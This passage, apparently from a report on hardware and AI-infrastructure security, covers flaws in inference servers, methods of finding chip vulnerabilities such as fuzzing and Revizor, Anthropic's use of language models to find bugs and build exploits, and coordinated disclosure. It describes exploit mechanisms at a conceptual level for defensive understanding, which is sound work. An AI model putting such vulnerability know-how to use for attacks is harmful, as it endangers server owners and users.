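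By then the maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still on by default, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), which advised operators to turn it off themselves. According to SGLang's settings page, which now covers version 1.0, a server refuses to start if a setting has an unreadable value, so a typing error should no longer leave an unsafe default in place unnoticed. The Block does not identify the flaw behind the NEAR AI breach, which NEAR AI has patched on all its servers.

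NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server had a different problem with internal data. To save time, Triton lets a customer put data in shared memory and refer to that memory by name, but it did not check whether the named area belonged to the customer. Triton's own processes also exchanged messages through shared memory, under a name that was supposed to be private. Jackson (2025) reports in *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* that an error message revealed this name. Researchers at Wiz showed that an attacker could use it to take full control of the server. NVIDIA fixed this in version 25.07, along with 14 other flaws.

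Attackers can exploit nearly all the flaws in internal messaging only by connecting to a port that customers don't need. According to vLLM's documentation, operators should block all incoming connections except those to the API. Oligo nevertheless found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly on production inference servers. A firewall would have protected these servers even before anyone knew about ShadowMQ, but it can't stop a harmful video link or a prompt-cache probe, because these arrive through the API port, which has to stay open.

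## How unknown flaws are found

Oligo Security and Wiz read source code to find ShadowMQ and the timing flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit, respectively. Outsiders cannot read the design of a commercial processor or GPU, so they mostly run programs on the finished chip and look for behaviour that should not happen. A crash is easy to recognise, but a leak or a hidden function may leave every result correct. Each search method therefore needs something to compare the chip with, and misses any flaw that the comparison does not reveal.

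### Timing a hidden structure

If a chip maker does not publish the size of a cache, a researcher can estimate it by writing a program that reads through a list repeatedly and measuring the average time per read. As long as the list fits in the cache, a read might take 40 clock cycles. A longer list forces some reads to go to slower memory, which raises the average. If the average is still 40 cycles for a 90 KB list but 70 for a 110 KB list, the cache holds roughly 100 KB. The researcher can also work out how the cache is organised by changing the distance in memory between reads.

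Timing measurements require only a precise clock and permission to run a program. The Toronto group used them to find which rows of GPU memory share a bank and how often the card refreshes those rows. Researchers compare the measured times with those a guessed design would produce, so they cannot distinguish between designs that produce the same times. The method also reveals little about features nobody thought to test for, such as the merging of reads that weakened early Rowhammer attacks on GPUs.

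### Fuzzing a processor

Fuzzing means giving a system huge numbers of random or systematically varied inputs and watching for misbehaviour. For a processor, the inputs are instructions.

Sandsifter, a tool that the security researcher Christopher Domas released in 2017, searches a processor for instructions missing from its manual. An instruction on an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make, can be up to 15 bytes long. That allows about 10^36 combinations, far too many to try. But many of the bytes in a long instruction are only data, such as a number to add. Sandsifter checks how many bytes the processor treats as one instruction and concentrates on the bytes that change this length. This leaves about 100 million candidates, which take roughly a day to test.

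Sandsifter compares the instructions a processor runs with those a disassembler recognises. Programmers write disassemblers from the published manuals, so if the processor runs an instruction that the disassembler does not recognise, it is probably undocumented. Domas used Sandsifter to find such instructions on chips from Intel, AMD and VIA, a smaller maker. Many other mismatches were mistakes in the disassemblers. Sandsifter can show that an instruction exists but not what it is for, and it would miss a function that stays off until software sets a secret control bit.

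It would also have missed Zenbleed, in which documented instructions worked incorrectly. In 2023 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, was running random programs on AMD processors. He had no list of correct results for these programs, so he ran each one twice and compared the results. One run was normal, and the other used barriers that forced the processor to finish each instruction before starting the next. Reordering and prediction are only supposed to save time, so both runs should have ended with the same values in every register, but on AMD's Zen 2 chips the values sometimes differed.

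Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2023) compares the cause of Zenbleed to a use-after-free, the kind of mistake behind the worst of NVIDIA's May 2026 driver flaws. The processor keeps a shared pool of storage slots and a record of which slot holds which register. When a program clears the upper half of a wide register, Zen 2 marks that half as zero and returns its slot to the pool. If the processor did this because of a wrong prediction, it later removes the mark, but by then the slot may hold another program's data. Ormandy's *Zenbleed* explains that standard functions for copying and comparing text use these wide registers, so the leaked data could include passwords.

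Ormandy's comparison misses flaws that make both runs wrong in the same way, such as a core always losing the same carry. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, found GhostWrite, a flaw in a processor from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, by comparing chips from different makers. They ran the same instructions on five processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set that many companies build chips for. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, they examined every case in which one chip's response differed from the others'.

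GhostWrite is a flaw in T-Head's C910 processor. Some of the chip's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once, write directly to physical memory and ignore the page table, so any program can change the data of any other program or the kernel. CISPA told T-Head about the flaw in February 2024, and in April it told Scaleway, a cloud company that had just begun to rent out servers with this chip. Owners can block GhostWrite only by switching off all vector instructions, which makes core functions of the processor unusable.

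This comparison misses any mistake that all the chips share. It also requires chips from several makers that run the same instruction set. Only NVIDIA makes chips that run its SASS instruction set, so a researcher could at best compare one NVIDIA generation with another.

Chip makers can fuzz a simulation of their design before manufacture, when flaws are still cheap to fix. *RISCover*, which describes a fuzzer for closed RISC-V chips, argues that this is not enough because simulations typically cover a minimal system, sometimes without main memory, and so miss flaws that arise when components interact. Simulations also slow down as processors become more complex.

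When people fuzz software, they can see which lines of code each test reached and steer later tests towards the rest. A finished chip normally gives no such information, which makes it harder to fuzz. *Fuzzilicon* (Lenzen, 2026) describes a way to get some of it on Intel chips. A debugging mode called "red unlock" shows which microcode each test has run, and the fuzzer then favours tests that reach new microcode. This works only on chips where researchers can turn that mode on.

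### Leakage contracts

Comparing results cannot reveal a flaw like Spectre, because every result is correct. To find such a flaw, a tester first needs to know what the chip is allowed to reveal, which a leakage contract specifies for each instruction. For example, a contract might allow an instruction to reveal which addresses a program reads but not the values stored there.

Let p be a program and d and d′ two inputs to it, meaning two sets of starting values for registers and memory. Let m be the state of the caches and predictors when the program starts. C(p, d) is the list of everything the contract lets an attacker observe, and H(p, d, m) is what an attacker can really observe on the hardware. The chip complies with the contract if, for every p, d, d′ and m,

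C(p, d) = C(p, d′) ⟹ H(p, d, m) = H(p, d′, m).

If two inputs look the same under the contract, they must also look the same to someone who measures the chip.

An example adapted from *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) shows how a chip can fail. A program reads item x of a list that starts at address 100. If y is less than 10, it also reads item y of a second list, which starts at address 200. With x = 10 and y = 20 or 30, the program should read only address 110, but a processor that wrongly predicts the outcome of the check also reads from the second list.

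| Addresses an attacker can learn | y = 20 | y = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Under a strict contract, which covers only reads the program really makes | 110 | 110 |
| Under a looser contract, which adds reads after a wrong prediction | 110, 220 | 110, 230 |
| On the real chip | 110, 220 | 110, 230 |

The two inputs look the same under the strict contract, but the chip reveals a difference between them, so it violates that contract. Under the looser contract the inputs already look different, so the chip can reveal a difference without violating it. The looser contract accurately describes a chip with this Spectre flaw, and a programmer who reads it knows that y needs protection.

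Revizor, an open-source tool, searches real processors for violations. It works in rounds:

1. It generates a random program, at first only eight instructions long, and 50 random inputs.
2. An emulator, a program that imitates the processor's documented behaviour, runs each input and records what the contract permits an attacker to see. Revizor groups the inputs whose records match.
3. The real processor runs the same program on the same inputs, and Revizor measures which parts of the cache have changed.
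4. Revizor compares these measurements within each group. A difference is a violation.

The tool compares measurements of the chip with each other, never with the emulator, so the emulator can be built without knowledge of the hidden design. The tester needs a written contract and full control of a machine with little background activity.

Revizor took just under five minutes on average to find the Spectre flaw from the list example on an Intel processor, using a contract that allowed no leaks through speculation. Oleksenko and colleagues attribute the speed to the large number of programs that show such a leak, since a tester has to hit only one of them. They also found a new variant, in which the time a division takes depends on the numbers involved and could leave a trace in the cache. Existing defences already blocked this variant.

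### How Revizor found AMD's scheduler flaws

Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended the tool to test the boundaries between virtual machines, between ordinary processes, and between the kernel or host and the programs they manage. Crossing such a boundary runs microcode that outsiders cannot read, and the measurements then vary even when the input stays the same. Revizor therefore repeats each measurement and compares how often each outcome occurs, using the standard statistic

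χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected,

where "expected" is the average of the two inputs' counts.

For example, one input might leave a certain trace in 30 of 40 runs and another in 28. The expected counts are 29 runs with the trace and 11 without, so χ² is 1/29 + 1/11, or about 0.13, and the difference is probably noise. If the second input left the trace in only 10 runs, both expected counts would be 20 and χ² would be 100/20 + 100/20 = 10, which suggests a real leak. To save time, Revizor starts with 15 runs per input and continues, up to 320, only if it finds a difference, so it can miss a leak that would show only in later runs.

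The researchers tested three Intel and three AMD processors for a total of 88 machine-days, running almost 30 million programs and taking over 20 billion measurements. They found all six known types of leak that their set-up could reveal and four new ones, with two false alarms. One new leak let a virtual machine on a Zen 4 chip read another's cached memory, one bit at a time. Another exposed bits of roughly the last 32 values the processor wrote to memory, including those the kernel wrote. AMD disclosed these two leaks, known as transient scheduler attacks, in July 2025, 13 months after the researchers reported them.

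Revizor can show that a chip leaks without showing why. When the researchers wrote their paper, they did not know what caused the leak between virtual machines. Microsoft's project page for the tool now explains it. The cache uses a short tag, calculated from the virtual address, to help find data. Sometimes the tag matches data that does not belong to the program, and the processor briefly treats the read as complete and continues with the wrong data.

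The two other leaks were minor, and AMD does not plan to fix them because the exposed information is not sensitive. However, they contradict a white paper in which AMD had stated that its chips did not have this type of flaw. The campaign did not include a Zen 5 chip, so it could not test AMD's mistaken assurance about that generation.

The same tests can check whether a fix works. Linux developers nearly adopted one patch for a known leak through division, but replaced it with another after reviewers objected. Tests with Revizor showed that the rejected patch did not work and that its replacement did.

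### Proof needs the design

Revizor can find violations but cannot prove that a chip has none, because compliance is defined over every possible program and nobody can test them all. Formal verification can prove this mathematically, but it needs the chip's design, usually as code that describes how data moves between circuits in each clock cycle. Outsiders cannot verify a commercial chip this way because they do not have its design. Earlier researchers had proved that small model processors with toy instruction sets comply with leakage contracts.

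The two approaches can support each other. CheckMate, a tool that searches processor designs for known attack patterns, had predicted that a write could change the cache even if the processor made the write because of a wrong prediction. Two papers proposing Spectre defences assumed that it could not. In 2021, Oleksenko and colleagues put that assumption into a contract and tested Intel processors against it. They found no violation on Skylake but found one on Coffee Lake, a later generation.

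Chip makers have the designs, but formal proofs become hard for something as large as a whole processor. According to Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, commercial formal verification tools handle specific concerns within individual blocks of a chip. For larger systems, Arteris recommends tracking the flow of information, a method it also sells.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove safety properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. The work exposed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. The proofs concern compiled RISC-V code, so they assume that the processor follows the RISC-V specification. On a chip with the GhostWrite flaw, another program could overwrite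 the library's memory, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Language models that search for flaws

A language model can compare code with what the programmers seem to have intended. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for flaws with a new model. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and wrote a report. Another copy discarded reports that were wrong or unimportant.

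One of the finds was in FFmpeg, the media library that vLLM uses to decode video. A video frame consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. Each entry has 16 bits, and the value 65,535 means "no slice". The slice counter was not limited to 16 bits, so in a frame with enough slices, a real slice could get the number 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an area outside the picture as part of that slice and write outside its memory. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, and random changes to them almost never produce tens of thousands, but someone reading the code can deduce the flaw by noticing that the counter can exceed what the table entries can hold.

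By Anthropic's count, the model had found thousands of high-severity and critical flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. The model was also much better than Anthropic's previous model at turning flaws into attacks. In an experiment with known Firefox flaws, it built 181 working exploits, while the previous model had built two in several hundred attempts.

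Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched on 7 April. Many maintainers had probably not yet heard of the flaws in their software, because people checked each report before Anthropic sent it.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic had not published the model's false-alarm rate. Contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, but the model had already filtered those reports. The objection matters less for memory errors, because an automatic checker can confirm them. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox bugs from an earlier model, all were real. The objection matters more for logic bugs, where a program breaks one of its own rules without doing anything a checker would flag.

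*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's tests of four methods on 21 known logic bugs. For these tests, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model the unpatched code.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and testing suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove the code correct, informally | 8 | 21 |
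| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses a program with unknowns in place of specific inputs | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the analysis confirmed 2 |

Giving a model the rule for what the code was supposed to do made more difference than the choice between the two best methods. The model found nearly every bug with the rule but missed about half without it. Good documentation should therefore help people who search for flaws this way, whether they mean to fix them or exploit them.

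### Firmware, closed chips and binaries

The same study found a new flaw in the update process of Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks whether firmware is genuine. The flaw could have let unverified firmware run. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* reports that Google and Anthropic, each using its own AI models, also independently found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, open-source code used in many servers' firmware. AI can evidently find serious flaws in firmware, but in both cases the source code was public.

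AI agents can also search compilers for bugs. *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes spending over $10,000 in one afternoon on agents that searched LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components that NVIDIA's compiler builds on. The agents reported hundreds of plausible bugs, including many that produce wrong machine code. Days later, Lebar estimated that a newer model had cut the cost per serious bug to perhaps a fifth.

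Arteris argued in spring 2026 that flaws in chips would be harder for AI to find than flaws in software, because models learn from examples and few chip designs are open. It counts fewer than 900 in the OpenCores archive, against 395 million public software repositories on GitHub. Schneier and Lie made a related point about unfamiliar software, listing medical-device firmware and older embedded systems among the areas where Mythos was probably weakest. A model also cannot read a design that the maker keeps secret, so it cannot check whether the circuit matches what its designers intended, as a model did with FFmpeg's code.

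Arteris added that chips lack the widely shared components that let one software bug affect thousands of products. This argument is less convincing, because Kocher and colleagues found the Spectre vulnerability in every processor they tested that uses speculative execution.

Outsiders can test closed designs, as GhostWrite and the AMD flaws show. Arteris expects AI to automate much of that work by reading every published paper, patent and erratum and then trying millions of variations on real hardware. *μRL* (2025) describes a narrower AI agent that has already done something similar. It learned by trial and error to write instruction sequences for two generations of Intel processors, and some of the sequences leaked data through speculative execution.

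Closed firmware is easier to examine than closed circuits because owners often have a copy of its machine code. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from such binaries, search it for flaws, and check each suspected flaw against the original binary. They report using this method to find firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. No patches existed yet, so they gave no details that outsiders could check.

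Automated analysis of binaries had worked before, without a frontier model. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Firmware flaw affects numerous generations of Intel CPUs* reported that Eclypsium's automated system had found a serious flaw in Phoenix start-up firmware for machines with 6th- to 14th-generation Intel processors. NVIDIA distributes the program for the H100's GPU System Processor as a binary, so a model could in principle examine it in the same way, but the H100's circuits are not available to download.

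### What a clean search is worth

Suppose an owner thinks there is a probability p that a chip has a certain kind of flaw, and a search would find such a flaw with probability q. If the search finds nothing, and it never raises false alarms, the probability that the flaw is there anyway is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

When Oleksenko and colleagues repeated their successful searches with different random programs, Revizor missed the leak in 4% of the runs. If q, the chance that a search finds a leak that is present, is 0.96, then a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a leak from 50% to about 4%. But the 0.96 applies to leaks Revizor had already found at least once. For a kind of leak it cannot find, q is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

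In these tests, Revizor could miss some leaks because it did not handle programs whose code changes while they run and normally left out jumps whose destination depends on data. Branch Target Reuse needs code that changes, so a processor could have passed all of Revizor's tests and still had that flaw. Microsoft's *Hunting speculative information leaks with Revizor* reports that an earlier improvement to the tool uncovered two types of leak that manual and automated analyses had both missed.

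The chance q that an AI search finds an existing flaw is uncertain because the model may remember a published bug instead of finding it. In its study, Anthropic asked nine models about the 21 bugs without showing them the code, and there were nine bugs that no model recognised. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 from the code alone, but only five of those nine. With q = 5/9, a search that finds nothing lowers an even chance that a flaw exists to about 31%. Nine bugs are too few for a precise estimate, and all of them were in software with public source code.

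When searching for flaws, the program that directs a model can matter as much as the model itself. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a test on one unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An AI agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours, and leading models found it only some of the time. A local model found it every time because the program directing it went through the code file by file. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that different models find different subsets of the bugs in the same code, so when one model finds none, another still may.

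Which flaws are published also depends on where people look. AMD long had fewer reported side-channel attacks than Intel, and LRQA's *Zenbleed AMD side channel attack targets vectorised functions* attributes this largely to researchers' greater interest in Intel's chips. Arteris counts one entry tagged as a hardware weakness in the US vulnerability database in 2010, 115 in 2020 and 566 in 2025. Chips became more complex over that period, but Spectre and Meltdown also prompted many more people to look for flaws.

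## How flaws are disclosed and patched

Someone who finds a flaw in a chip can rarely fix it. Usually only the maker can change the chip's microcode, and the correction then passes through several other companies before it reaches a machine. Most finders therefore tell the maker in private and agree on a publication date, a practice called coordinated disclosure. For a processor flaw, the usual path looks like this:

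1. The finder reports the flaw to the maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which contacts every company it thinks may be affected.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw, works out which products have it and prepares a repair.
3. Under embargo, the maker briefs the companies whose help it needs. These are mainly server makers, the largest cloud providers, and the developers of operating systems and hypervisors (the programs that run virtual machines).
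4. Cloud providers patch their own machines where they can.
5. On the agreed day, the maker publishes an advisory with a CVE number, and the finder publishes the research.
6. Owners install the update and usually have to restart.

Delivering a patch often depends on a company that did not cause the flaw. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed several flaws in its EPYC server processors. One of them, a missing lock on some hardware registers, could let a local administrator run code on the chip's security processor. AMD sent the fixes to server makers and told customers to get the finished BIOS updates from them. AMD's notice does not include release dates for those updates.

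Intel released a microcode update for one of its processor flaws through system makers and in a public repository, from which an operating system can load it. Intel also planned a "TCB recovery", a later change to its attestation system that lets customers tell patched machines from unpatched ones.

### The Spectre embargo

Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding undisclosed vulnerabilities, reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero normally publishes a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, but this repair required updates to microcode, compilers, operating systems and browsers, and the companies agreed to disclose both Spectre and Meltdown on 9 January 2018.

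Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the main commercial distributors of Linux learned of the flaws during the embargo. According to the Wall Street Journal, Intel also told Lenovo and Alibaba, two large Chinese customers, before it told the US government. Intel later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Many smaller cloud providers and the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, found out from the news. Because of the secrecy, even Linux developers who knew of the flaws worked on separate fixes at different companies and could not compare them.

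The flaw became public early because the work to fix it was visible. Linux developers publish every change to the kernel, and in late 2017 they were hurrying to give the kernel its own page tables. The change slowed computers down, so outsiders guessed that there was a serious reason for it. On 26 December an AMD engineer hinted at the cause when he asked the other developers to exempt AMD's chips, explaining that these did not speculatively read memory that a program had no right to access. The Register, a technology news site, reported an Intel design flaw on 2 January, and Google and the other finders published the next day, six days earlier than planned.

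Companies that had known for months mostly had to release their fixes a few days early, while those that had not been told had to start from nothing. CERT/CC, which had received no warning either, at first recommended replacing the processor, then changed its advice to installing updates.

Seven months had not been enough to produce reliable patches. Microsoft paused a Windows update that left some AMD computers unable to start. On 22 January, Intel asked customers to stop installing new microcode that was causing unexpected restarts. These faults would probably have been worse if the companies had disclosed the vulnerabilities in the summer of 2017, but more testers might have caught some of them.

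### GPUBreach, GPUThor and other recent cases

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice on Rowhammer. Google paid the researchers $600, which is very little for an attack that gives an ordinary GPU program full control of the host, although Google had made neither the memory nor the driver. The team also published its attack code, which lets owners test their own cards but saves attackers some work.

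The same Toronto group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and made it public 118 days later, on 25 August. NVIDIA had known since April that ECC was no longer a reliable defence, but until 21 August it left in place its earlier statement that enabling ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

An embargo is easiest to justify when someone is using the time to build a repair. A driver update can't fix a weak memory cell, and owners could have taken most of the August notice's precautions in April. The delay can still be defended. Cloud providers may have needed those four months to change how they share cards, although nothing public shows what they did in that time. A hint that ECC could fail might also have led other people to look for the method.

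Another case from 2026 was more conventional. Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium found a flaw in several makers' start-up firmware, and CERT/CC notified AMI and Cisco on 8 April. AMI confirmed the next day that its firmware was affected. It told its customers on 8 September in *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2026), which gave the flaw a severity score of 8.7 and named the firmware version that fixes it. Cisco had meanwhile found that its servers had a variation of the flaw that needed its own CVE number.

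| Flaw | Private report | Public | Time between | Available on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | June 2017 | January 2018 | 7 months | Many patches, some of them faulty |
| AMD's first two scheduler flaws | June 2024 | July 2025 | 13 months | Firmware and operating-system updates |
| GPUBreach | November 2025 | Spring 2026 | About 5 months | Existing advice on ECC |
| AMI's firmware flaw | April 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months | New firmware version |
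| GPUThor | April 2026 | August 2026 | 4 months | Revised advice, no patch |

Vendors sometimes release a fix well before disclosing the flaw. ServerNews' *AMD предупредила об уязвимости в процессорах на базе Zen 2* describes a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 chips that could let an ordinary program run code with the kernel's privileges, or let a virtual machine reach its host. AMD disclosed it in May 2026, but firmware updates for the desktop and laptop chips had been out since late 2025. DonanımHaber's *AMD Ryzen işlemcilerde ciddi TPM açığı keşfedildi* reports that AMD gave board makers fixes in May 2026 for two flaws in the TPM, the component that stores a computer's security keys. Several board makers released BIOS updates in June and July, before AMD's announcement. According to The Hacker News, the microcode for the Turin flaws was public from 23 September, about seven weeks before the disclosure.

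This arrangement favours owners who install every update as it appears. Owners who wait for a notice before scheduling a restart stay exposed without knowing it. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

Vendors also sometimes announce a flaw before all the fixes are out, as AMD did in 2025 with the random-number generator in its Zen 5 chips. TechSpot reported that the generator could return zero far too often, which might make encryption keys predictable, and that AMD expected to finish the fixes by January 2026.

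### How a posted fix exposed the EDK II flaw

A server can start from a program it fetches over the local network, which lets administrators set up hundreds of machines without visiting them. During this process, its firmware also accepts error messages from the network. EDK II, an open-source firmware codebase, copied these messages into a fixed-size buffer without properly checking their length. An overlong message could overwrite neighbouring memory and let an attacker run code before the operating system and its defences had started.

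TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* credits Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google with discovering CVE-2026-97631, a flaw with a severity score of 9.5. Press accounts give its age as 16 or 18 years. Matrosov and Holmes had planned to publish in January 2027, but in September 2026 AMI posted a proposed fix on GitHub, where anyone could see which lines of code were at fault. According to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*, the community that maintains EDK II adopted the fix on 15 October and published its advisory a week later.

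The weeks between AMI's post and the advisory were probably the most dangerous part of the episode, because anyone who followed the project's code could have learned of the flaw, but server owners had received no warning. Once the fix was visible, publishing the advisory quickly was the better choice, even though few makers had updates ready. The Linux developers had faced the same problem in 2017, since an open-source project normally has to make a fix public to adopt it.

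The number of affected servers is unknown, and TechRadar's headline overstates the evidence. Intel found no vulnerable products among those it still supports, but said board makers might have added the code to their own firmware. Arm said the flaw did not directly affect its products. An attacker needs some control of the local network. According to Jesse Michael of Eclypsium, cited in TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*, attackers must also adapt the attack to each server model, firmware version and configuration. When TechRadar reported the flaw, there was no evidence that anyone had used it.

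The fix has to go from EDK II to the firmware makers, then to the server makers, then to each owner. On 28 October the German hosting company Hetzner was still checking whether its machines were affected, and advised customers not to restart any that used network start-up. Installing new firmware requires a restart, so a careful owner would switch off network start-up first. Switching it off also protects machines whose makers no longer support them, on which the security researcher HD Moore expects the flaw to remain indefinitely.

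Makers had been warned about this part of EDK II before. In August 2023, CERT/CC told AMI about PixieFail, a group of flaws in the same network start-up code, and AMI issued a statement in January 2024. CERT/CC suggested that suppliers consider moving to a newer start-up method that uses encrypted web connections. Several groups began fuzzing the code after PixieFail but evidently missed this flaw.

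### What each kind of repair can change

The right repair depends on where the fault is and on which parts of the machine its maker can still alter.

| What changes | Restart | What it can repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode | Usually the whole machine | Behaviour that microcode controls, but not fixed circuits such as Intel's memory-encryption engine | Some operations may become slower |
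| Firmware | The whole machine | Start-up code, management functions and settings that the machine locks as it starts | Downtime, and a wait for the server maker |
| Driver | At least every program using the device | Mistakes in the driver, such as those GPUBreach used, but not weak memory cells | Interrupted work |
| Operating system | Usually the whole machine | Separation between programs, as for Meltdown | Slower switching between programs and the kernel |
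| Settings | Often the whole machine | Only attacks that need the setting | Lost speed, memory or features |
| New silicon | Replacement of the chip or machine | Almost anything, if the maker changes the faulty part | New hardware and a long wait |

Some flaws need two of these repairs. For servers with its Turin chips, AMD calls for both new firmware and an operating-system update. Cloud customers can update the operating system themselves but depend on the provider for the firmware, and Google had not explained how customers could tell when the servers running their virtual machines had received it.

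The same flaw can also have different fixes in different products. AMD's Zen 2 flaw has a firmware fix on desktop chips, but for the EPYC 7002 server line AMD recommends a defence in the operating system. An EPYC 7002 server running an older operating system may therefore be unprotected even with the newest firmware.

Installing a patch does not always put it into effect. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two serious flaws known as PHP2Shell. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) warns that the old code stays in memory until the web server restarts. Companies that serve AI models can usually restart their machines a few at a time and move customers' requests to the others. Machines in a large training run are harder to patch because they work in step, so the operator has to stop the whole run or wait for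 it to finish.

Intel's Hyper-Threading erratum has no fix. Hardwareluxx suggests that new microcode or a different distribution of threads across the cores might avoid the conditions that cause the delay, but Intel has promised neither. Hardwareluxx also expects Raptor Lake-Next, a newer line due in 2027, to have the same flaw if Intel reuses the affected chip revisions.

### The chip makers' releases of November 2026

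Intel and AMD publish many of their security fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday because Microsoft does the same. In May 2026 they released just over two dozen advisories covering 70 vulnerabilities (SecurityWeek, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2026). In November they released more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities (Kovacs, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2026).

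Several of the November flaws concern hardware and software used for AI. OffSeq's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026), a partly machine-written summary of Kovacs's article, lists three critical flaws in the software that moves Intel's confidential virtual machines between servers. One could let an attacker run code remotely. AMD's flaws include high-severity ones in its Instinct accelerators, which compete with NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and in the technology behind its confidential virtual machines.

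Fixes were ready for most of the flaws. AMD expects to deliver some of the remaining fixes only in 2027, so owners know about flaws they cannot yet remove. Intel will not patch BigDL, a discontinued deep-learning library, and advises users to uninstall it or stop using it.

Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft shipped over 5,100 security patches in the first eleven months of 2026, after averaging about 100 a month a year earlier, and that Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase. As with NVIDIA's driver flaws, the larger total may only reflect more searching.

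Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. Some 95,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2026, while Krebs on Security cites a count of 217 additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, or about one for every 440. The catalogue can include only attacks that somebody has noticed, and hardware leaks seldom leave a trace, so the real share is higher by an unknown amount. Even so, an owner who cannot install every patch at once does better to start with the flaws in the catalogue than with those that have the highest severity scores.

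### Longer secrecy or faster repair

Attackers can exploit a published flaw before owners install the fix. They reportedly exploited LMDeploy's image-link flaw within about 13 hours of its advisory. A fixed version existed, but a company that installs updates once a week, or tests them for a day first, would have been too late. This speed is a strong argument for keeping the details of chip and firmware flaws secret until most owners can install a repair, which can take months to reach them.

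Secrecy protects nobody from an attacker who already knows, though. Attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell several days before PHP's developers released the patches on 21 October. The longer an embargo lasts, the greater the chance that somebody else finds the flaw. If that chance is r in any one month, then over n months it is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If r is 3%, the chance is 11% over four months and 19% over seven. If r is 10%, those chances rise to 34% and 52%. These values of r are illustrative, but finders often duplicate each other's work. Three teams reported Meltdown independently, and Google and Anthropic each found the EDK II flaw. AI tools let many more people search the same code, so r is probably rising. An embargo that was reasonable in 2017 may therefore be too long now.

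In November 2026, after a week of outages at large organisations, the Associated Press reported that rushing to patch flaws found with AI can itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected.

Microsoft 365 failed for about 80% of its customers on 12 and 13 November. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) traces the failure to a July software update with a bug that appeared only under heavier loads than Microsoft had tested. The failure shows why a short test can miss a serious fault, but it is weak evidence against hurried security patches because it is unclear whether the July update fixed a security flaw. Windows updates in the autumn also broke some VPN connections and left some computer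 owners unable to switch a security feature called Smart App Control on or off.

Help Net Security advises owners to try each patch on less important machines first, with a quick test prepared in advance. That seems right for most updates, but owners do not have time for it when attackers start exploiting a flaw within hours of the advisory. Blocking access to the flaw, for instance with a firewall, is then often quicker than patching.

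### Who must be told by law

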